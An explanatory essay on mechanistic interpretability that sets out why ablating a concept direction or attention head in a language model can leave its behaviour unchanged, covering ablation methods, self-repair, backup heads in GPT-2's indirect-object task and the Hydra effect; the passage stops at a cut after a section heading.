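# Why Removing a Concept Direction Can Leave a Language Model's Behaviour Unchanged

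## What removing a concept direction tests

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the next word from them. Researchers look for concepts in these activations, such as whether a noun is plural, whether a statement is true, or how deeply a bracket is nested. Often a concept has a concept direction, meaning a single direction in the space of activations where an activation's position along it shows whether the concept is present.

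Finding a concept direction does not show that the model uses it. To test this, researchers usually run the model, remove the component of its activations along the direction, let the computation continue, and see whether the behaviour that should depend on the concept goes away. Quite often the behaviour stays, even though the direction demonstrably carries the concept and the removal works as intended. Sometimes this is because the model never used the concept, but several other mechanisms produce the same result.

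### The residual stream and the directions in it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, typically of several hundred or several thousand numbers, at each token position. Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Both parts compute an output from the current vector and add it to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step at layer l as

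z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where a_l is the attention output and m_l the MLP output. After the last layer a normalisation step rescales the vector, and a matrix turns it into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Raising a token's logit by 2.0 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 7.4.

The final vector is a sum, so we can calculate how much each part of the model contributed to it. A layer can remove something from the residual stream only by adding its negative, so information written early tends to remain available. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the stream to an addressable memory, in which attention heads write to small subspaces and read from them.

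To find a concept in the stream, researchers usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier (most often a logistic regression) that predicts a label from the activations at one layer while the model's own weights stay fixed. In a typical recent example, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) trains a probe to distinguish "does A cause B" from "does B cause A". It keeps each question in the same data split as its reversed version, so the probe cannot score well by recognising the pair, and it runs a control with shuffled labels. These precautions matter because a probe can reach high accuracy by memorising the words in its training data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard guard against this, a control task that assigns random labels to word types.

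One way to get a concept direction v is to train a probe and divide its weight vector w by its length. Another is to subtract the average activation of texts that lack the concept from the average of texts that have it, then scale the difference to length one. The two methods can give different vectors. Probe weights tend to tilt away from axes with a lot of unrelated variation, because that variation makes the classes harder to separate, while the difference of means points from one average to the other regardless of that variation. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) identifies each of its candidate directions by four choices: the exact label, the token position, the method of construction and the component of the model. "The truth direction" of a model therefore depends on several choices, and a failed ablation is mainly evidence about the particular vector that was removed.

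Removing a concept direction is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions or small linear subspaces. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) worry that this hypothesis is too restrictive a foundation and prefer to find the right units of analysis by experiment.

### Deleting a direction

Directional ablation is one line of arithmetic. For an activation h and a direction v of length one,

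h' = h − (h·v)v

The product h·v is a number, the activation's coordinate along v. Multiplying v by that number gives the part of h that lies along v, which the formula subtracts from h.

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions and v = (0.6, 0.8). A text with the concept gives h = (2, 1). Its coordinate along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, so the ablation subtracts 2.0 × v = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). A text without the concept gives h = (0.2, −1.4). Its coordinate is −1.0, and the ablation again leaves (0.8, −0.6). Both texts now have the same vector, so no later step that receives only this vector can treat them differently.

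Now suppose the second text had given (−0.2, −1.1) instead. Its coordinate is also −1.0, so the original probe gives the same output as before. But ablation now leaves (0.4, −0.3) rather than (0.8, −0.6). If texts with and without the concept differ in this way systematically, a newly trained probe can still separate them, and so can the next layer of the model. The formula always removes the coordinate, but the concept may remain in the rest of the vector, which in a real model has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The refit check, which means training a new probe on the ablated activations, shows whether the concept is still linearly readable. If it is, one can repeat the deletion until no linear probe beats chance, which is a form of linear erasure.

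The effect also depends on where in the model the direction is removed. If the experimenter ablates it only at layer 10, layer 11 receives a vector with no component along v, but its own output may add one back. Layer 11 can also use information from other token positions, and if the experimenter edited only one position, the concept may remain at the others. Ablation at every layer prevents later layers from restoring the component at the edited positions. The experimenter applies the formula to the initial vector and to everything each layer adds. Since a sum of vectors with no component along v has none either, the coordinate stays at zero at every layer.

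Ablating v at every layer blocks only v, and different directions may carry a concept at layers 10 and 20. This edit doesn't show where in the model the direction mattered. It also disturbs more of the computation, so a drop in performance is harder to attribute to the concept. Still, a null result is stronger when v is ablated at every layer, because it rules out the possibility that the model restored the same coordinate.

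### What goes in the place of the deleted part

Many of the relevant experiments remove the whole output of an attention head, neuron or layer, rather than a direction, and must replace it with another value. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), an early study of image classifiers, states that the replacement value should not depend on the input, and that the choice of value can matter a great deal.

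Ablation commonly replaces a component's output in one of three ways. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on another text, drawn at random, and averages the effects over many draws. Suppose a head's output along some axis is 5 for singular subjects and 7 for plural ones. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a value the later layers never received in training. Mean ablation sets it to 6 if the two kinds of subject are equally common, and resample ablation sets it to 5 or 7, depending on the draw. All three stop the output from depending on the current text's subject, but only zero ablation also removes the constant part, the 6 that is present for either kind of subject. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete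 what varies across the chosen texts and keep what is constant. The test therefore depends on which texts are chosen. If every text in the set has a plural subject, neither method removes plurality.

Researchers often criticise replacing an output with zero for this reason. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model, but uses it in the main experiments and repeats them with means as a check. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces the output with the constant that harms the model least. In the 2018 image classifiers, however, zeros did significantly less damage than means.

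Directional ablation, as the formula stands, is zero ablation of a single coordinate. Mean ablation instead sets the coordinate to its average, c, using h' = h − (h·v − c)v. If a coordinate normally runs between 5 and 7, setting it to zero pushes the activation well outside its usual range, and some of the resulting damage may have nothing to do with the concept. This is mainly a problem when interpreting a drop in performance. If the answer stays the same, the unusual value is unlikely to be the reason.

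### Necessity and sufficiency

All these deletions test necessity by removing something and checking whether the behaviour disappears. A test of sufficiency starts from a run in which the behaviour is broken, restores one thing, and checks whether the behaviour returns. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes both tests using pairs of prompts such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Copying activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run shows which activations are necessary for the answer "Rome", while copying from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run shows which are sufficient to produce it.

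The result of removing a component doesn't imply the result of restoring it, or vice versa. Suppose component C produces the right output if either A or B supplies the concept. In this case, which philosophers call overdetermination, C still works when only A or only B is removed. Someone who removes one component at a time may conclude that neither matters, although removing both would break the behaviour. A sufficiency test would show that restoring either A or B on its own repairs a broken run. If C instead needs both A and B, removing either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one doesn't repair it.

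A null result in a necessity test is therefore a reason to run the sufficiency test as well. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) runs both on models that process images and text. It replaces the part of an activation that lies along the directions for a concept, such as a country, and records whether the model stops naming the capital correctly. It then restores that part and records whether the correct answer returns. It reports the share of examples that pass each test and the share that pass both. However, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that restoring a component late in the model can bring back the behaviour without showing where the important step took place, because that component already reflects the computation of every earlier layer.

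### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component can raise the correct token's logit directly, by adding its output to the final sum, and indirectly, by changing what later components output. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect as the change in the logit when they change the component's output but hold every other component's output at its value from the undisturbed run. If the final normalisation is also held fixed, the direct effect is the component's output multiplied by the token's row of the output matrix. The total effect is the change in the logit when later components also respond to the change.

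One would expect the total effect of removing a helpful component to be at least as large as the direct effect, because the removal takes away its own contribution and also deprives later components of an input. In practice the total effect is often smaller. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the gap as

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

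Suppose an attention head contributes 2.0 logits directly to the correct token. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, which contributes about zero directly to this token, so the direct effect changes by −2.0. But the logit falls by only 0.6. Self-repair is the difference, −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, so later computation has restored 70 percent of the loss. This head would rank below one that contributes 0.8 logits and gets no repair if heads were ranked by ablation alone.

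The 1.4 is a net figure. Some later components may have lost 0.5 because they no longer received the head's output, while others gained 1.9. If the removal had caused a drop of 2.8, the same formula would give −0.8, and Rushing and Nanda treat a negative value for a helpful head as breakage in later components rather than repair. The model's weights don't change, so no learning is involved. The later components respond within the same forward pass, the single run of the model that produces the next token.

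McGrath and colleagues give a toy example in which the repair is complete. The output y is the sum of x and a backup term. Normally x equals the input u and the backup term is zero, but if x differs from u, the backup term becomes u. Setting x to zero therefore leaves y equal to u, so x has no total effect on y even though its direct effect is the whole output.

This arithmetic suits components that write to the logits. A concept in the middle of the network may have almost no direct effect on any token, because it matters only through what later layers compute from it. If removing it barely changes the logits, the experimenter can't tell from that alone whether later layers repaired the concept or didn't use it, and has to check whether the concept becomes readable again in later activations.

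### Three claims that a null might bear on

When an ablation changes nothing, it can seem to count against any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that the layer encodes the concept. A probe that works on new texts, with proper controls, is evidence for this, and the ablation result has little bearing on it. But encoding a concept is not enough to represent it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment one could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word. They follow the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who holds that for an activation to represent a feature, it should carry information about the feature, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be able to misrepresent the feature. A probe tests only the first condition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*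 (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in statistical terms. Probe accuracy estimates an association, which is a different quantity from the effect of an edit, and evidence about one does not justify claims about the other.

The second claim is that the model uses this direction, meaning that later steps take the coordinate along v as input and the behaviour depends on the result. Directional ablation tests this claim. The answer can depend on which part of the model is tested, so a concept with no effect on one behaviour may well drive another. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders* (2026) examines a particle physics network with two output modules that work from the same final activation. One estimates a particle's direction and the other estimates the uncertainty. Removing the readable concepts, or writing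 them in, changed the uncertainty estimate but not the direction estimate.

The third claim, that the model uses the concept at all, is much wider than the second because it covers every direction, layer and format in which the concept might occur. A null result on one vector is therefore weak evidence against it. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that reading a drop as proof of dependence and reading a null as proof of independence both assume the ablation removed the concept from the layer. Testing the third claim also requires that the concept not reappear in later layers. Even a clear result would not show how the model uses the concept, since, as Geiger and colleagues note, ablation studies address only whether it does.

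Removing a concept direction can leave behaviour unchanged because the model doesn't use the concept, but there are five other possible explanations. The first is redundancy, in which other directions, positions or components already held the same information before the deletion, and the model uses those. The second is recomputation, in which later layers derive the concept again from inputs that the ablation did not touch. The third is compensation at the output, in which the concept stays deleted but later components change their own contributions to the logits and partly offset the effect. The fourth is nonlinear survival, in which no linear probe can find the concept but the model's nonlinear layers still can. The fifth is that the test could not have shown an effect whatever the model does, for instance because the deleted direction hardly varied between texts or because the task could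 be solved without the concept.

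## Backup heads in GPT-2's indirect object task

The best-documented case of a model keeping its behaviour after losing the parts that produce it involves attention heads, not a concept direction. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". When they removed the heads that produce this answer, the model still favoured "Mary" almost as strongly, because other heads made up for most of the loss.

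### The task and the circuit

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the model preferred that name 99.3 percent of the time.

Both names occur earlier in the sentence, and the model has to repeat the one that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues found a circuit (a subset of the model's components) of 26 attention heads that is mostly responsible for this behaviour. At the second "John", some of these heads attend back to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared. At the final word, "to", the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) retrieve this information and use it to steer the last group,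 the name movers, away from "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head. To confirm that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would output if it attended only to a single name. For all three heads, that name was among the top five tokens in more than 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

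Wang and colleagues removed a head by mean ablation, replacing its output with the average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. The average retains the information that a name belongs at this point in the sentence, but not which name it is or whether a name has occurred twice.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to break. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, to about 3.4. When they measured the direct effect of every head again, different heads were producing the answer.

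They classed eight of these heads as backup name movers, taking every head that had an effect of more than 2 percent after the removal and no other role in the circuit. They describe this cutoff as arbitrary. The eight heads don't all behave alike. Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) closely resemble name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. One favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and pushes the model away from predicting that name.

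Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't have responded to the removal. They are in layer 9, alongside two of the name movers and one layer before the third, and every head in a layer reads the residual stream before that layer adds its output. Their output is therefore the same with or without the name movers, and their measured effect can change only through later MLPs or the final normalisation. They are a case of redundancy, since they were already copying before the intervention. The backup heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond, at least to the loss of the two name movers in layer 9.

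Wang and colleagues also removed heads one after another within the circuit, holding everything outside it at average values. Removing the first two name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26 and then to 1.91, but removing the third raised it to 2.11. Removing six of the backup heads in turn then brought it down to 0.81. No single removal in the sequence lowered it by more than 0.42. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference by about a fifth in the isolated circuit but by 5 percent in the whole model, so heads outside the circuit probably help compensate as well.

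The MLPs after the first layer also mattered more together than individually. Removing any one of them made little difference to the task, but when Wang and colleagues removed all eleven, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model preferred "John". Testing these MLPs only one at a time would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model didn't need them.

A circuit can also reproduce the intact model's score without including the backup heads. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit with no backup heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's. They therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the whole model respond alike when both lose the same heads. Their 26-head circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal made the two logit differences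 diverge by as much as 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore still missed components that matter once others are removed.

### Heads that suppress less

Part of the repair happens without another head copying "Mary" in place of the name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain this part by what heads 10.7 and 11.10 do in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. When they deleted everything else head 10.7 does, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions remained across a large sample of web text.

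In the indirect object task, the name movers write a prediction of "Mary" into the residual stream. The suppressing heads then attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, though not by enough to change the answer. Without the name movers, there is less of a prediction to suppress. If the name movers add 3.0 to the logit of "Mary" and a suppressing head subtracts 1.0, removing the name movers also removes the suppression, so the logit falls by 2.0 instead of 3.0. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, self-repair is 1.0.

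McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing only what the suppressing heads receive from the name movers with values from a sentence with unrelated names. The two heads then attended about equally to "Mary" and "John", with a remaining gap in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

They then removed the name movers, measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference had changed, and divided each change by the total. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair. Wang and colleagues had already seen that head 10.7's contribution turned positive after the removal.

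McDougall and colleagues multiplied the weight matrices of the name movers by those of later heads to see how copying a name affects the later heads' attention to it. Across 141 names, copying a name generally made suppressing heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. In the intact model, then, the name movers' output keeps the backup heads from attending to "Mary". Removing that output lets them attend to "Mary" and copy the name.

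Copy suppression is a clear example of one explanation for a null result, compensation at the output. The backup heads that respond to the ablation are closer to another, recomputation. The ablation did not change the word "Mary" at its own position in the sentence, so a later head can retrieve it from there again.

One direction in the name movers' output raises the logit of "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues removed this direction from the signal that later heads receive, most backup heads contributed about as much as before, so something in the rest of the output must hold them back. The researchers could not determine what it represents. Their result suggests that deleting only the "Mary" direction from the name movers' output would remove the name movers' direct contribution while leaving most backup heads switched off. This might harm the behaviour more than deleting the name movers'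 whole output does.

It is unclear why models develop such backups. Wang and colleagues guess that they result from dropout, a technique that randomly sets activations to zero during training and so trains a model to work with parts missing. But McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in models trained without dropout.

### Why a backup looks unimportant in the intact model

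A researcher who ablates one head at a time will underrate not only the name movers but also the backup heads, which do little while the name movers are working. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show with a small example that better measurements of the intact model can't always fix this. Let q be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and let a be the activation of a backup head, normally 1. Suppose the strength of the answer is

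q + (1 − q)a

In the intact model q is 1, so the expression equals 1 whatever a is, and ablating the backup, which sets a to 0, changes nothing. The gradient, the rate at which the answer changes with a, is 1 − q, which is also 0. A head that has no part in the task can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect. In this example, then, no score based on measuring each head individually in the intact model can distinguish the backup from the irrelevant head. Removing the main heads sets q to 0, and the answer then depends entirely on a. Real backup heads rarely have no effect in the intact model, so such scores can still provide some signal in practice.

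Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head twice. They first ablate it in the intact model. Then they remove a primary set S, here the three name movers, and ablate the head again. Its score is the growth in its effect:

growth = E(head, with S removed) − E(head, with S present)

E measures how much the ablation changes the model's output. It is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability, averaged over many texts. If every logit shifts by the same amount, E is zero, which is correct because the probabilities don't change. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of one half. If ablating a head lowers the first logit by 0.1 and leaves the second alone, E is 0.0025. If the same ablation lowers the first logit by 2.0 after the name movers are removed, E is 1.0, and the head scores 0.9975. A head scores zero if ablating it has an equally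 large effect in both conditions, even when that effect is large.

The subtraction separates backup heads from heads that are always important. It also requires only two ablation runs per head, whereas testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take more than 10,000 runs.

### How well the method finds the backups

Gong and colleagues tested whether their score ranks the eight documented backup heads above the other heads. They report the ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0. Their method reached 0.91. Scoring each head by ablating it alone gave 0.33, which is worse than chance because the backup heads have less effect in the intact model than most other heads. The best gradient method, which is designed to account for self-repair, reached 0.82. A second version of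 the paper reports 0.941 for the method and 0.758 for the same calculation without the subtraction.

The comparison with 0.82 is not quite fair in either direction. Gong and colleagues gave their own method the list of name mover heads, which the gradient method did not have. A different gradient method that did have the list scored only 0.63. But their own method scored only 0.60 when it had to find the name movers itself, so it is a way to complete a circuit that someone has already partly found. With only eight backups to find, its lead over the best gradient method is also too small to be statistically reliable. The list of eight is rough too, because Wang and colleagues used an arbitrary cutoff.

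Ranking heads by a much simpler score, how strongly they are active at the same time as the name movers, does almost as well, at about 0.92. Being active together doesn't show that one head can replace another, so Gong and colleagues also tested what their top eight heads do.

Removing the name movers raised the documented backups' direct contribution to the logit difference from 0.57 to 1.68, while the logit difference itself fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers while freezing the backups (holding their outputs at the values from the intact run) lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is about half of what the backups had gained, possibly because later heads could still adjust. Freezing the method's own top eight heads instead lowered the logit difference by 0.90.

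The completion test follows Wang and colleagues' idea of completeness. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from the whole model and from a partial circuit, and compared the two drops. When the circuit contained no backups, the drops differed by 0.47. In the knockout test, they removed the name movers and eight selected heads, then measured how closely the result matched that of removing the name movers and the documented backups. They compared the logit differences, and they compared the full output distributions using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

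| Eight heads chosen by | Loss when frozen | Completion gap | Knockout mismatch, logit difference | Knockout mismatch, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' list | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Growth in effect | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Effect after removal, without subtraction | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 | 0.46 |
| Random choice | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.47 |

Lower is better in the last three columns. Heads chosen by their effect after the removal, without subtraction, did best on completion, but freezing them had almost no effect, so they matter to the task without taking over from the name movers. A good completion score is therefore not enough to identify a backup. The knockout result is weaker than it looks, because a mismatch of 0.99 in the logit difference is not far below the 1.24 for random heads. The match in the output distribution and the freezing test are better evidence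 that the method found heads that carry out the repair.

The evidence is thinner outside this task. Gong and colleagues compared the score with directly measured repair in 12 cases covering four kinds of attention head. Agreement was positive in 11 cases, but the average rank agreement was 0.123, where 1 would be perfect. They also used the method to complete circuits for continuing repeated sequences in eight other models. It beat a random choice of heads in all eight, but beat taking the next most typical heads for the task in only five.

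Experiments on GPT-2 small show that a single ablation can greatly understate the effect of the heads it removes. In one set of runs, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.22. When Gong and colleagues accounted for the backups their method found, the drop was 1.76, eight times as large.

### Neurons and sparse features

Researchers often ablate units smaller than a head, and the smaller the unit, the more easily a null result can arise just because other units do the same work. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) built a 125-million-parameter language model in which some MLP units compute explicit combinations such as "A and B" or "A and not B". A few of these units track features that a person can recognise without further analysis, which makes them natural targets for ablation. Oskin found that each of these units is individually redundant,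 although the model does causally use the features they track. If several units track the same feature, ablating one tests only whether the model needs that unit.

Sparse autoencoders can produce the same situation. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One concept may be spread over several features. If three features that respond to plural nouns contribute 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to the signal that later layers use, removing the strongest leaves 0.9 of the original 1.5, which may still be more than enough for the right verb form. Each feature might instead respond to a different kind of plural noun, so that ablating one affects only some of the sentences. In both cases the researcher has to remove the whole group before concluding that the model ignores plurality. Because the group can also serve other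 concepts, the researcher should compare any drop in performance with the drop from removing a random group of the same size.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how much a group of neurons can do that its members can't do alone. Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons at a time and tested all 4,096 subsets. One experiment used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* that requires the model to identify Simba before answering "Scar". Yavuz copied in the 12 neurons' activations from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", to which the answer is Simba. Across three small models, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the correct one in 28 of 32 questions, while doing the same with random neurons never did.

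In 20 of those 28 questions, no single neuron was enough to change the preferred answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest effective subset had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Someone who tested these neurons one by one, and recorded only whether the answer changed, would have seen no effect. The cause is different from the one in the indirect object task. Each neuron had only a small share of the effect, so backup or repair isn't needed to explain the null result. The effect of a subset was close to the sum of its neurons' separate effects, scaled down by about a fifth, and strong interactions between pairs were rare.

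For 17 of the 28 questions, Yavuz also found two non-overlapping subsets of neurons that each changed the model's preferred answer. This happened more often when the model was initially less confident. However, activations from unrelated two-step questions also considerably reduced the model's preference for the correct answer, so the content of the simpler question does not explain all of the effect.

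Yavuz's other experiment shows that the result can depend on the replacement value. A small model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the right and wrong options by 27 percent, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The effect also held for reworded and new questions. These results would usually suggest that the neurons are important for knowing capitals, but the margin hardly changed when Yavuz instead gave them their values from other capital questions.

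The two ablations gave different results because the neurons' activations were nearly constant. Their typical size was 2.53, and they differed from their average by only about 0.12 from one question to the next. Zero ablation removed this signal, which the rest of the model relies on, while resample ablation replaced each value with one almost identical to it. The null result from resampling is the better guide to whether these neurons hold the answer, since a neuron with nearly the same value for every country gives later layers very little information about which country the question named.

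## The Hydra effect in a model recalling facts

In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers left the answer almost intact because other heads compensated. McGrath and colleagues found a similar response when they removed whole attention layers from a much larger model that was recalling facts. They called it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the model's leading token, and lower it less after an ablation. Both responses make an ablated layer look less important than one would expect from its output, but only the first involves another layer taking over its function.

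### Two measures of a layer's importance

The model has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, with the same architecture and training setup as DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements for testing methods that edit what a model knows. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and the model has to supply the object, "baseball". For each prompt, they tracked the token that the intact model ranked first.

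They measured each layer's importance for this token in two ways. The first, unembedding, gives the layer's direct effect. They multiplied the layer's output at the last prompt position by the output matrix, holding the final normalisation fixed, and subtracted the average logit over the whole vocabulary.

The second measure, resample ablation, gives the total effect. It replaces the layer's output at the last position with its output on 15 other prompts in turn, and the total effect is how far the leading token's logit falls. The effects of single replacements varied a lot, but on average the replacements reduced the layer's direct effect to about zero.

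For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer lowered the token's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. The drop should have been at least that large, because ablation also removes an input that later layers may need. The drop and the direct effect also correlated poorly in all but the late layers. The logit is a sum of direct effects, so wherever the drop was smaller than the layer's direct effect, the later layers must together have contributed more to the logit after the ablation than before it, unless the final normalisation made up the difference.

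### Ablating layer 18

McGrath and colleagues measured every layer's direct effect in the intact run and again after ablating a single layer, to find out which later layers changed. In one example they ablated attention layer 18, which had a large direct effect on the leading token. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP layers had been lowering the token's logit, and they now lowered it by less.

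Some invented numbers show how these changes combine:

| Part of the model | Direct effect, intact | Direct effect, layer 18 ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 18 | 3.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| Attention layer 20 | 0.6 | 1.8 | +1.2 |
| Late MLP layers | −2.0 | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 0.7 | −0.9 |

Here layer 18 has an importance of 3.0 when measured by unembedding, but only 0.9 when measured by ablation. The later layers compensated for the other 2.1, or 70 percent of the 3.0.

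### How much of the loss comes back

McGrath and colleagues considered their individual examples largely anecdotal, so they ablated each layer on every prompt. For each ablation, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and called the sum the compensatory effect. For each attention layer, they fitted a straight line across prompts relating the compensatory effect to the layer's direct effect. A slope of 1 would mean that compensation grows as fast as the direct effect lost through ablation, and a slope of 0 would mean that compensation doesn't depend on that loss.

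In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, the later layers restored about 70 percent of the loss. The slope was below 1 at every layer after layer 13, so these ablations still lowered the logit. McGrath and colleagues admit that the name does not quite fit the myth, because the Hydra grew back more heads than it lost, whereas in the model sometimes only one attention head becomes more important, and the repair is partial.

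The 92 percent reported for layer 23 is the share of variance that the fitted line explains, not the share of the loss that later layers restore. If later layers restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the line would still explain 100 percent of the variance. The compensation at layer 23 is therefore very regular, but not necessarily close to complete.

The relation does not hold for the earliest and latest layers. Ablating an early layer has a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because later layers depend on its output. Ablating a very late layer has little effect beyond the direct one, because few layers remain that could respond to the change.

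The source of the compensation also changes with depth. Attention layers contribute considerably more after early ablations. By layer 22 the MLP layers' response predicts the compensation better, and at layer 23 almost all of it comes from MLP layers that lower the leading token less than they did before the ablation. So hardly any attention heads take over where compensation is most regular. The 70 percent figure combines both kinds of response, so it doesn't measure how much backup components contribute.

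### Late MLP layers that lower the leading token

McGrath and colleagues call the MLP layers' behaviour "erasure". In their toy model of it, the output is the sum of x and a later term that always equals −x, so the output is always 0. Ablating x changes nothing because x never influenced the output. Ablating x also changes nothing in their toy model of a complete backup, but there the output keeps its correct value because something else supplies it.

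Erasure in real models is partial, as with copy suppression in GPT-2. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, so ablating the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x. The other 0.7x counts as self-repair, but nothing has replaced the missing component. Its net contribution was only 0.3x, so the ablation effect measures it better here than the direct effect, which is an overestimate.

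*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) identifies heads in a four-layer model that consistently remove what earlier heads wrote. In this model, unembedding an earlier head's output can suggest that the head affects the prediction, even though later heads cancel that effect.

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) also supports the MLP finding. It examines questions with several correct answers, which the model lists one after another. Blocking the last token's attention to itself made the late MLP layers give higher logits to all the answers, and the increase was largest for the answer due next. This suggests that the MLP layers partly offset the loss of the attention output.

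Erasure may serve to adjust the model's confidence. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) finds that neurons that suppress tokens are densest in the final layers of all the models it examines. These neurons could make the model more confident by lowering the logits of wrong tokens, or less confident by lowering the leading token's logit. McGrath and colleagues tracked only the leading token and left open whether the late MLP layers recalibrate the model more broadly.

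### Layers that cancel the layer before them

A related pattern appears in many models even when nothing is ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, used cosine similarity to compare the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the output of the layer just before it, with an average similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not show this opposition. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each model, and MLP layers appeared to do most of the correcting.

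Patrawala and colleagues approximated each layer's response to small changes in its input and looked at the directions in which the previous layer had written most. The later layer cancelled some of these directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half. The researchers suggest that one layer writes several possible features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this.

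If this is right, a probe could find a concept direction in one layer's output that the next layer deletes. Ablating the direction would change little, unless the next layer also uses the concept before deleting it. A null result would correctly show that the model makes little use of that direction, even though the direction does carry the concept.

Patrawala and colleagues also varied the strength of a layer's contribution before passing it to the next layer. Doubling it led to more correction, and weakening it to less. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer sometimes began to write in the same direction as the missing vector, especially early in the model. This looks more like replacement than just an end to erasure, since the next layer now adds some of what was lost. But removing a layer's whole output puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use,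 so the response may have little to do with how the model normally works.

### Assigning credit when components compensate

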